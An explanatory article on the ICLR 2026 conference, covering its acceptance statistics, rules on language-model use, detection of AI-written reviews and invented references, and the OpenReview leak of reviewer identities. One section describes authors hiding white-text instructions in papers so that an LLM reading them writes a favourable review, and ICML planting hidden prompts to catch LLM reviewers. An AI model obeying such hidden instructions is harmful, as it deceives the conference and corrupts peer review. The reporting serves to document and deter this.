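# ICLR 2026 in Rio de Janeiro: AI-written reviews, the reviewer identity leak, and the safety and interpretability research

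## The conference and how it chose its papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is an annual machine-learning conference and, with NeurIPS and ICML, one of the three most influential in the field. It focuses on representation learning, which most people now call deep learning. Neural networks are trained to learn which features of an image or a sentence matter, whereas engineers once picked those features by hand. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, created the conference in 2012, partly as an experiment in scientific publishing, according to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016).

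ICLR held its fourteenth conference at the Riocentro convention centre in Rio de Janeiro from 23 to 27 April 2026. Microsoft, one of the sponsors, had more than 150 accepted papers. During the review process in November 2025, there was an outcry over AI-written papers and reviews, and ICLR (2025) promised to act. A leak that month also revealed the names of anonymous authors and reviewers.

Acceptance at ICLR matters more than an outsider might expect, because in computer science the conference paper is usually the publication itself, not a preview of a journal article as a conference talk is in many sciences. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, note that computer science conferences review full-length papers, typically rank level with journals or above them, and are where work is published in its final form. Bengio has said that this system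 keeps a research group going from one deadline to the next roughly every two months. Bengio estimates that a PhD student now finishes with at least 50% more papers than 20 or 30 years ago.

### How big it was, and how selective

Reviewers read and score the submitted papers. An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends which to accept, and a senior area chair supervises a group of area chairs. The program chairs set the rules and make the final decisions. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) has the following figures for the last two editions.

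| | 2025 (Singapore) | 2026 (Rio de Janeiro) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Accepted papers | 3,704 | 5,357 |
| Acceptance rate | 32% | 27% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 |
| Senior area chairs | 71 | 79 |
| Participants | 11,137 | 9,954 |

Of the 9,954 participants in 2026, 7,054 came in person and 2,900 took part online. Attendance fell while submissions rose by 68%. ICLR nearly doubled its area chairs, so each had slightly fewer papers than the year before, but the number of reviewers grew by only 18%. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) collected 46,748 reviews from the 2025 cycle for *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, or about 2.6 for each reviewer on the fact sheet. In 2026 there were 76,139 reviews, or about 3.5 each.

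That last total comes from ICLR's retrospective on the cycle, in which the program chairs report that 18,054 reviewers wrote the reviews. The fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers. The lower figure probably counts people who submitted a review, and the higher one everyone on the reviewer list. The retrospective also lists 5,355 accepted papers, compared with 5,357 in the fact sheet.

The acceptance rate needs more care. The program chairs report 5,355 acceptances, 8,408 rejections and a rate of 27.4%, which is the share of all 19,525 submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers before the end, and the organisers desk-rejected another 779, meaning that they threw them out for breaking a rule, without judging the science. Only 13,763 papers received a decision, and about 39% of those got in. (The parts add up to 59 more than the stated total, so somebody has counted a few papers twice or under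 different rules.)

For an author wondering whether to submit, 27% is the more accurate figure, because most withdrawn papers would probably have been rejected. Authors withdrew them after seeing their reviews, and the average withdrawn paper scored 3.4 out of 10, compared with 4.0 for rejected papers and 5.4 for accepted ones, according to Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics from public records. The choice of denominator also changes the comparison between years. On Paper Copilot's counts, the share of decided papers that were accepted was 40% in 2024, 43% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so by this measure 2026 was about as selective as 2024. The headline rate fell more sharply, partly because desk rejections rose from 1.3% of submissions in 2025 to 4.6% in 2026.

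### One paper's way through the cycle

Authors registered an abstract by 19 September 2025 and uploaded the full paper, up to nine pages excluding references and appendices, by 24 September. Both went to OpenReview, the web platform ICLR uses for submission, review and discussion. It launched in 2013 to let conferences experiment with peer review, and NeurIPS and ICML now use it too. Every author needs a profile there, so the platform stores every author's real name and has to hide it from people who aren't supposed to see it.

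ICLR uses double-blind review, so reviewers do not see who wrote a paper and authors do not see who reviews it. Under ICLR's author guide, a paper that revealed its authors' identities faced desk rejection. The guide also required anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. Each submission needed at least one author registered to review three or more, unless none of its authors had the publication record to qualify. Many reviewers therefore had papers of their own under review, which gave the organisers leverage over them.

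Reviewers then marked which papers they did or did not want, and software assigned three reviewers to each paper. The area chair could replace up to two of them and had to add a fourth by hand. Area chairs therefore knew the reviewers' names, but they did not know the authors' names, according to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs. That made it hard for them to notice when they were judging a friend's work, so ICLR asked senior area chairs to watch for conflicts of interest that the system had missed.

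Many submissions were not fully anonymous, because ICLR lets authors post their papers under their own names on arXiv, a public server for research papers that have not yet gone through review. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found that 37.8% of the papers that received a decision were already on arXiv when reviewing began. ICLR's reviewer guide recommended ignoring these versions. Papers from more prestigious institutions scored higher whether or not a public version existed, but the gap between the least and most prestigious institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points wider when one did, on a scale that runs to 10. When Zhao and colleagues measured prestige by the first author's institution alone, they could not distinguish this difference from chance. Authors who post early may also differ in other ways from those who wait. Overall, revealing authors' identities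 through arXiv seems to have had a small effect on the average score.

Reviewers had from 10 October until the start of November to write their reviews. In each one they summarised the paper, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and asked the authors questions. They also marked soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. In the two previous years the possible ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, with only one point between 5 and 6, where most borderline papers fall. Average scores from 2026 are therefore not comparable with older ones.

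On 11 November ICLR released the reviews to authors and the public, without the reviewers' names. The papers were also public, without their authors' names. Anyone with an OpenReview account could now comment. Authors, reviewers and area chairs stayed anonymous, but everyone else had to use their own names.

The discussion period was scheduled to run until 3 December. Authors posted replies, known as rebuttals, and could upload a revised paper, while reviewers could change their scores. Kargaran and colleagues found that in the 2025 cycle, reviewers raised 23% of their scores and lowered about 1%. Acceptance depends on how a paper ranks against the others, and nearly a fifth of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards.

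Many papers score close to the cut-off, so one reviewer's change of mind can change the decision. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a simple model of the 2026 cycle that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, up to the actual number of acceptances. In this model, about 30% of decisions flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changes their rating by one level. The real process is less mechanical, since area chairs sometimes depart from the averages. In 2025, according to Paper Copilot, a paper with an average rating of 3.7 was accepted and one with 7.5 was not.

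The plan was for reviewers and area chairs to continue out of public view after 3 December, with video meetings about borderline papers if the area chair thought them useful. The area chair then writes a metareview that sums up the case and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs read their groups' metareviews to keep the standard consistent, and they take hard cases to the program chairs. The leak disrupted this part of the schedule. The decisions still came out on 25 January, the date in ICLR's *Call for Papers*, though the author guide had listed 22 January.

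ICLR publishes the authors' names on every submission, including rejected ones, when it announces decisions. If a paper is withdrawn, ICLR publishes its authors' names immediately, and nobody can delete the paper. Reviewers' names are supposed to stay hidden from authors and the public permanently.

### Why rejected papers stay online

Most conferences make less of their reviewing public. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to release those of rejected ones. ICLR's openness goes back to LeCun's proposal *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, which complains that selective conferences favour small improvements on known methods and delay original work, sometimes for years. One of LeCun's examples is SIFT, a technique for recognising objects in images. Two conferences rejected early versions around 1997, and LeCun says the 2004 journal article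 was the most cited paper in all of engineering in 2005.

LeCun's remedy was to separate publishing from judging. Authors would post work as soon as they thought it fit to read. Reviews would be public documents that others could cite and rate, which would give reviewers a reason to write good ones. LeCun conceded that the main way this could fail was a flood of terrible papers, but thought that unlikely because posting a paper would not in itself earn credit.

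ICLR adopted only half of this. It made the reviews public but kept the selective accept-or-reject decision, which gives people a reason to try submitting weak papers. Its review is now also double-blind, which LeCun disliked because anonymous authors risk little by submitting poorly developed work. ICLR restores some of that risk by keeping rejected and withdrawn papers public with their authors' names attached, and it warns first-time submitters about this.

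Researchers generally like ICLR's openness, but far fewer support the release of rejected papers. Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 ICLR 2025 participants in August and September 2025. Over 80% supported publishing the reviews of accepted papers. Only 27% supported releasing all rejected manuscripts, although 72% thought that doing so deters AI-generated junk. Their main fear was that reviewers at the next conference would find the old rejection and hold it against the paper. A third of reviewers also worried about being identified. All respondents had taken part in a fully open conference, so the survey probably understates the objections of researchers who avoid such conferences.

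Rao and colleagues used an AI system to check 4,244 reviews and found those from ICLR 2023 about 6.5% more correct than those from NeurIPS 2022. The difference is small, and the two conferences differ in ways besides openness, so it is hard to tell whether openness makes reviews better.

### The rules on language models

In August 2025, a month before the deadline, ICLR's program chairs published two rules for the use of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Anyone who used an LLM had to disclose it, and people remained responsible for whatever they submitted, even if an LLM had produced it. The chairs based both rules on the conference's existing Code of Ethics, so breaking them carried the same penalties, up to the desk rejection of a person's papers.

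The rules let authors use an LLM to polish their prose, draft whole sections, suggest ideas, write code for experiments or analyse the results. They could conceivably even submit research that an LLM had produced from start to finish, provided a human author took responsibility for it. If the model invented a fact or copied a passage, it counted as the authors' offence. The program chairs wanted authors to declare any LLM use in both the paper and the submission form, but the author guide required a section on it only where the LLM had done enough to count as a contributor. This left it unclear whether authors who had only asked a chatbot to fix their grammar needed to disclose it.

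Reviewers could use an LLM to make their writing clearer, and the review form had a field for declaring this. The program chairs did not ban reviews written entirely by an LLM, but they warned that such a review could break the Code of Ethics if it contained falsehoods, for which the reviewer would be responsible. Giving the paper to the model might also violate the duty to keep unpublished work confidential, in which case the reviewer could lose all of their own submissions. The same rules applied to area chairs writing metareviews. The program chairs did not specify which uses of an LLM would breach confidentiality, and the duty is slightly odd for a conference that posts the manuscripts publicly online.

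The program chairs were firmer about hidden instructions, which some authors had begun to put in their papers to make any LLM reading them write a positive review. The instruction might be in white text on a white background, so that a human wouldn't see it but a reviewer who pasted the file into a chatbot might get a positive review back. The chairs classed this as collusion, reasoning that the author had asked for a favourable review and received one, and they held the reviewer responsible too. If the trick failed, they still treated it as attempted collusion by the author.

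All of this depended heavily on reviewers' honesty. A reviewer who had a chatbot write the whole review had a strong incentive to leave the disclosure field blank, and an area chair then had to notice. ICLR's later *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use an LLM for any part of a review to submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between that assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation. The organisers suggest that reviewers consider submitting their original assessment instead of using an LLM.

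## Reviews and papers written by AI

Within days of the reviews' release in November 2025, authors were sharing strange ones on social media, including one that asked 40 questions. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects more cases. One reviewer complained about too much empty space in a paper, probably because a chatbot had failed to read the figures and treated them as blank. Another pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its opening remarks. A third paper's authors withdrew it after a reviewer insisted that it lacked information it contained.

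Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a bounty to anyone who would check the whole cycle for AI text. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects such text, took up the offer and published the results on 18 November in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025).

### What Pangram measured

Pangram downloaded the papers and reviews from OpenReview. Ordinary PDF software garbled the papers' tables and line numbers, so Pangram extracted the main text with optical character recognition. It then removed the formatting in case it caused false positives. The detector classified each paper segment by segment, which gave the share of the paper that was AI text. For the reviews, Pangram used a newer model called EditLens, which sorts texts into five levels: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited,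 and fully AI-generated.

EditLens classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Over half of all reviews showed some AI involvement, including those that people wrote and then tidied up with a chatbot.

Authors used AI less than reviewers did. About 61% of papers were mostly human-written, and 9% were more than half AI text. Several hundred were fully AI-generated, and ICLR removed some others before Pangram could count them. Papers with more AI text got lower scores. Emi suspects that their authors used AI as a shortcut, though inexperienced authors may also use more AI.

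If the AI reviews had been spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews would have had a 61% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.79⁴) and about a 20% chance of getting two or more. AI reviews probably clustered in some fields, which would lower the first figure, but it should still be roughly right. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's labels to find about 9,000 papers, nearly half of all submissions, that had both a fully human review and a fully AI-generated one.

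### How far to trust the 21%

Emi says the detector wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 human-written texts as AI. Even if humans had written all of the roughly 76,000 reviews, that rate would produce about 8 mistakes. As a control, Pangram ran EditLens on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It marked none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. But Pangram sells the detector and measured these rates itself.

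In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) independently tested Pangram and four other detectors. They took real reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs polish them or write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, although some of those may have been in its training data. It also labelled 3.1% of the polished human reviews as AI.

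That last error alone would not change the 21% figure much. If people had written 30,000 of the ICLR reviews and polished them with a chatbot, Pangram would have wrongly labelled about 900 of them, and the true share would be about 20%.

The bigger problem is that Saha and colleagues told the LLM to preserve the content of the reviews it polished, and did not show it the paper. When they dropped these precautions, the LLM added new points and Pangram labelled the results as AI significantly more often. Many real reviewers probably polish without such precautions, or jot down a few points and ask a chatbot to expand them. It is unclear whether such a review should count as fully AI-generated, and detectors use different cutoffs.

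In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) ran another detector on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. The detector relies on the tendency of AI reviews of the same paper to make the same criticisms.

| | Fully AI-generated | AI-refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Pangram) | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors flagged more than half of the reviews as involving AI. Nobody knows the true labels, so comparing the detectors can't show which is right about the rest.

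Authors' complaints give Pangram's results some support. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) searched 159,775 author comments and found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only 2 as fully human. However, Pangram had put its results online during the discussion period, so some authors may have looked up their reviews before complaining. The 58 reviews are also a tiny sample compared with the 15,899 that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated.

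A reasonable estimate is that a chatbot wrote nearly all the words in 21% of reviews. The share in which it also supplied all the judgements is probably lower, perhaps much lower.

### Did AI reviews change the scores?

Emi found that AI reviews gave higher scores than human ones, and concluded that reviewers were using AI to judge papers as well as to write the reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by pairing a fully human and a fully AI-generated review of the same paper, using about 18,000 reviews in all. The AI reviews averaged 4.43 and the human ones 4.13, a gap of 0.30 points, or about 7%, though they describe it as 10% in one place and a full point in another. If AI wrote one of a paper's four reviews, a gap of that size would raise the paper's average score by less than 0.08 points.

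Human and AI reviewers differed more in their criticisms than in their scores. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness, while AI reviewers were 136% more likely to bring up reproducibility and 84% more likely to bring up scalability.

None of this shows that AI caused the higher scores. Pairing reviews of the same paper rules out paper quality as the explanation, but the reviewers may still have differed. Someone who has a chatbot write a review may be busier, less expert or more generous than a reviewer who doesn't, and may have picked the score before opening the chatbot.

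Reviewers probably did not just copy the chatbot's score. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviewers had given these papers an average score of 4.3. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months before reviewing began, gave 6.8, and two open-weight models gave 7.9. If reviewers had routinely copied scores like these, the gap would have been far bigger than 0.30.

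Newer models are less generous, but they still don't fully match human judgements. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 papers to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three scored accepted papers above rejected ones, but their scores did not separate orals, the few papers that ICLR picks for talks, from accepted papers shown as posters. The human ratings did, but ICLR used those ratings to choose the orals, so the comparison favours the humans.

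*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it reports a randomised experiment, run at ICML 2026 with the conference's organisers. One policy banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. For 16,877 papers, the authors accepted either policy, and the organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to the ban.

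| | LLM ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the groups' scores differed by 0.002 points.

This is good evidence that permitting limited help has little effect on scores, but much weaker evidence about AI use itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a way it forbade. Pangram classed 48% of a sample of reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those from the others.

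The two groups therefore differed in AI use by only about 13 percentage points. The ICLR gap would be about 0.15 points when rescaled to ICML's narrower range of scores. If every AI-assisted review scored that much too high, the groups' scores would have differed by about 0.02 points, which is less than the margin of error of 0.07. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Abdulhai and colleagues report.

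### Catching AI reviews and invented references

ICLR's program chairs responded soon after Pangram published its results. They said they would use detectors only to decide what area chairs should look at, and would reject a paper only if someone found concrete evidence, such as a false claim. They also asked authors to confidentially report, with evidence, reviews that contained false claims or invented references.

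ICLR ran two detectors on every review and alerted the area chair only if both marked it as entirely LLM-generated. The area chair then considered the alert when judging the review's quality. ICLR already sent similar alerts about very short reviews. The program chairs did not want to punish a reviewer with sound judgement for getting help with the writing, but if a reviewer repeatedly wrote poor reviews, they dropped that person from future cycles.

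Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but by less if both mistake the same polished human writing for AI text. It also means that more AI-written reviews go undetected. The chairs' retrospective doesn't include the number of reviews that both detectors flagged, so it is hard to tell how much the system achieved.

Hallucinated references, citations to works that do not exist, were easier to prove. ICLR used software to extract the references from each submission and look for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs checked them all again by hand. At least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and let authors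 appeal. These rejections partly explain the year's high desk-rejection rate.

To catch reviewers who used LLMs, ICML's organisers instead hid instructions in the PDFs for any LLM reading the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so the chance of even one false alarm among 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. They caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and rejected 497 of those papers. Nihar Shah, who worked on the scheme, told The Transmitter that researchers overwhelmingly supported it, although the article was headlined *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The scheme flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the rate of LLM use that reviewers admitted to. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the chatbot's output.

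### Should reviewers use AI at all?

One argument for tolerating AI-assisted reviews is practical. Saha and colleagues argue that no conference can enforce a rule that lets reviewers use AI only for polishing, because detectors confuse polished reviews with generated ones. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations.

AI can also help reviewers who are not native English speakers express themselves more clearly, and it can catch problems that people miss. In tests by Fichtl and colleagues, a GPT-5 review covered 52% of the weaknesses that a paper's human reviewers had raised, while a single human review covered 27% of those that the others had raised. This was partly because GPT-5 listed 36 concerns to a human's 11, and with equally long lists the two did about equally well. GPT-5 was still roughly as useful as another reviewer for finding flaws,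 although its scores were far too high.

Critics of AI reviews mostly object to AI doing the judging. The LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty* argues that LLMs let reviewers outsource their judgement without being accountable for it. Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist whom Emi cites, says AI reviews are so easy to produce that they will crowd out human ones within a few cycles. Checking whether an AI review is right also takes as much work as reviewing the paper.

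These objections are strong against fully AI-generated reviews but fairly weak against using AI to help with wording. A reviewer who secretly submits an AI-generated review replaces one that a person was meant to write. A conference that wants AI reviews can generate and label them itself, as AAAI, another large AI conference, did for every main-track paper in 2026.

### New limits for 2027

For the next edition, ICLR's program chairs tried to reduce the number of papers that need reviewing. Each person may be an author of at most 20 submissions, and at most one of those may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer is someone who has had a paper accepted at one of the major AI conferences or journals on ICLR's list. If authors exceed either limit and don't withdraw the excess papers, ICLR rejects their papers at random until they comply.

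The limit of 20 affects almost nobody, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The other limit matters more. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those had authors with several such papers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the group and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. (These figures are hard to square with the retrospective. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections in total. The chairs may have counted from a larger pool.)

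The chairs concede that many papers in this group were excellent. They also admit that the rule will hurt established researchers from other fields who have never published at a listed venue, and junior researchers with several good papers to resubmit after poor reviews. The rule may also give qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade their names as co-authors on papers they didn't work on. The chairs have asked people to report such offers, but it is hard to see how they would detect most of them.

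ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires every paper to include a statement on AI use. Authors must disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design or interpreting results. The policy only recommends disclosing help with drafting the text.

ICLR also offered authors AI feedback on their papers. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues announced that each author could have one paper checked for free between 11 and 18 September 2026. Only the authors saw the feedback, and ICLR did not use it in reviewing. When ICML offered the tool, 35% of survey respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond.

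ICLR released the 2027 reviews on 29 October 2026, and reviews of the same paper had more in common than they did the year before. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used an LLM to list the problems each review raised and match those that two reviews of the same paper shared. The overlap, which is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. A third review of a paper added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote all of Gusev's text and code under human supervision.

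AI use probably explains part of the rise. Across the two years, when a detector flagged two reviews of a paper as LLM-written or LLM-edited, they overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording can't explain most of that difference, because having an LLM rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than a point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Perhaps more reviewers now get their criticisms from a chatbot and write them up in their own words, which no detector would catch.

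## The leak of reviewer identities

On 27 November 2025, while ICLR's program chairs were still dealing with the AI-written reviews, they learned that outsiders could look up the names of the conference's anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs. Pangram had published its results nine days earlier.

The leak came from a search function on OpenReview, which keeps a record of who holds which role on which paper. Only people with the right permissions should be able to search that record, but for one kind of search the software did not check permissions and returned the real names behind the anonymous roles. Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025), which quotes OpenReview's own statement, found no official indication that passwords or private messages had leaked. The harm came from linking names to papers, which let authors find out who had given their paper a 2 and reviewers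 find out whose paper they were judging.

### Two days in November

OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after the first report, but somebody had already copied the names on a large scale. ICLR's post on the incident gives the following times.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 10:09 am | ICLR learns of the bug and alerts OpenReview |
| 11:10 am | OpenReview has fixed it |
| 12:09 pm | ICLR learns that a dataset with details of about 10,000 submissions is circulating |
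| 4:30 pm | ICLR stops reviewers from editing their reviews |
| 28 November, 5:30 am | ICLR finds that someone has posted comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers |
| 10:00 am | ICLR emails everyone involved to say that it will undo changes to reviews and replace area chairs |
| 9:30 pm | All reviews are back in their earlier state |
| 11:00 pm | The papers have new area chairs |

ICLR deleted the comments, and OpenReview blocked the person who had posted them. By 1 December every public copy of the dataset that ICLR knew of was offline, though private copies presumably still exist. The chairs said the dataset covered over 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference. They probably calculated that percentage from a total that included invalid submissions, since 10,000 is 51% of the 19,525 valid ones.

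It is less clear how long the names had been exposed. In the post on the incident, the chairs mention reports that people may have known about the bug and used it from 11 November, the day the reviews came out. In the later retrospective, ICLR dates the flaw to the start of the discussion period, "three weeks prior to the scrape". That period had started only 16 days before 27 November, so "three weeks" may be rounding. If it is exact, the flaw dates from about 6 November, when some late reviews may still have been coming in. In that case, a reviewer could have looked up a paper's authors before scoring it, and nothing ICLR did afterwards would have corrected for that.

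### Bribes, threats and sanctions

ICLR soon heard of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. It also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated multiple reviewers and offered them bribes. Reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. Neither of the chairs' accounts gives the number of cases or of scores that changed as a result.

Two months before the leak, Retraction Watch (2025) reported that OpenReview's staff had found 94 fake identities among thousands of reviewer profiles from AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 92 had verified email addresses at reputable universities, which publishers had relied on as proof of identity, and the other two used the domains of defunct institutions. The leak made it easier to corrupt reviewing, because anyone who wanted a better score could write to the real reviewer instead of trying to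 get an impostor assigned to the right paper.

On the day of the leak, ICLR warned that anyone who used or shared the names would have all their submissions desk-rejected and be banned for several years. OpenReview threatened to suspend accounts and said it would contact law enforcement agencies in several countries. The person who had spread the names was soon identified, and both ICLR and OpenReview banned them. ICLR also banned members of its community who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers. But many of the cases came from outside that community, and desk rejection doesn't penalize people who haven't submitted a paper.

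### Carry on, restart or reset

The chairs could have fixed the bug, punished the culprits and carried on. Authors would have kept any score increases from the discussion, and area chairs would have kept the papers they knew. However, some of those increases might have come from a bribe or a threat, and nobody could have reliably identified which, because reviewers raise many scores for honest reasons every year. Until the decisions came out, people would also still have had a reason to pressure the reviewers and area chairs whose names were circulating.

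Restarting with new reviewers and area chairs would have removed the tainted judgements, but it would have meant replacing about 76,000 reviews. The original reviewers had already written an average of 4.2 each. The chairs decided that this was an unreasonable load and would disrupt other conferences. A restart also would not have fully restored double-blind review, because the dataset included authors' names, which new reviewers could have looked up.

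Instead, they restored the text and scores of every review to what they had been at the start of the discussion period, kept the written comments, and gave each paper a new area chair whom outsiders could not identify. Reviewers could no longer change anything, so there was little point in bribing them.

This took much less work than a restart, but it put most of the burden on the area chairs. On average, each inherited about eight papers that went on to a decision, and had not been following the discussions of any of them. ICLR extended the area chairs' deadline to 6 January, put them in groups of three so that they could consult each other on hard cases, and let them ask for a lighter load.

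No option could make people forget the names, and an author who knows who rejected their paper may review that person's grant application in five years.

### Did honest authors lose out?

A hypothetical paper has scores of 4, 4 and 6, and its average of 4.67 is about midway between the 2026 averages for rejected and accepted papers. The authors run an extra experiment, both reviewers who gave it a 4 raise their scores to 6, and the paper now looks likely to be accepted. The reset then returns the scores to 4, 4 and 6, and the new area chair has to work out from the written exchange how the discussion would have ended.

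Suppose one of the sceptics had commented that the experiment settled their main objection and that they were raising their score to 6. The area chair can more or less restore that score. But if the other sceptic changed their score without commenting, or explained the change only by editing the review, the reset erased the evidence. This probably happened quite often. In the 2025 data that Kargaran and colleagues collected, about 13% of score increases came from reviewers who took no part in the written discussion.

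Some authors also lost the chance to raise their scores. ICLR froze the reviews with six days of discussion left, and in 2025 reviewers were most active near the deadline.

About half of the papers in the 2025 cycle ended the discussion with a higher average score than they started with. ICLR accepted 56% of those, compared with 8% of papers whose average stayed the same. The papers that rose had better scores to begin with, so the discussion does not explain the whole gap. But many papers are close enough to the cut-off that one changed score could affect the decision.

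Area chairs could recover some of what the reset had removed, because the original reviews contain hints about which scores will change. *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025 with scores from before and after the rebuttal. An LLM guessed the scores from the review text alone. Reviewers later raised their scores 31.9% of the time when the text sounded more positive than the actual score, and 8.3% of the time when it sounded more negative.

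Louis and colleagues also tried to predict which scores would move. Given a review whose score moved and one whose score did not, a model that used only the initial reviews could tell which was which about 75% of the time. Adding the exchange between author and reviewer raised this to 80%. A careful area chair who read everything could therefore do much better than chance, but would probably still misjudge a fair number of borderline papers.

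The chairs acknowledged the disruption, especially to people in the middle of productive discussions. They replied that area chairs always have to weigh the reviews, the authors' response and their own assessment, often without an answer from a reviewer. In 2025, for example, reviewers joined the discussion for only about half of all reviews.

After the decisions, they also reported that acceptance had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the reset had worked. The comparison is some evidence that the new area chairs did not decide at random or overrule reviewers wholesale, but it is weak evidence that the right papers were accepted. If every area chair had ignored the discussion and ranked papers by their reset scores, acceptance would have followed those scores very closely, but the invented paper would have lost everything it had gained.

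An overall trend can also hide large differences between groups of papers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and finds that acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% to 46.0% depending on the topic. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6 percentage points.

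A better test would compare the 2026 papers whose reviewers had written that they were raising their scores with similar papers from 2025. If ICLR accepted a smaller share of the 2026 papers, the reset probably hurt their chances. The retrospective doesn't include this comparison.

The reset was probably still the best choice, though it was unfair to some honest authors, mostly those whose reviewers had changed their minds quietly or late. Carrying on might have been unfair to fewer people, but it would have rewarded anyone who had successfully bribed or threatened a reviewer, and encouraged others to try the same at the next conference.

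### Other conferences and platforms

The bug affected every conference on OpenReview, but ICLR was affected most, partly because its discussion period was under way. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, had nearly finished its reviews. According to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), OpenReview's server logs showed that outsiders had obtained the identity of an area chair or senior area chair on only nine papers. The organisers replaced those chairs as a precaution, though they had no evidence that the papers' authors were responsible for the searches. They also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers whose earlier reviewers had been exposed.

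That response was far more precise than ICLR's, but its organisers published it on 17 December, almost three weeks after the leak. ICLR had to act within about a day because reviewers' names were already posted under hundreds of papers.

Other organisers mostly threatened penalties. ACL, the association behind the main computational linguistics conferences, warned of desk rejections and multi-year bans for anyone who used the leaked names. NeurIPS said in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* that it might also report offenders to their institutions.

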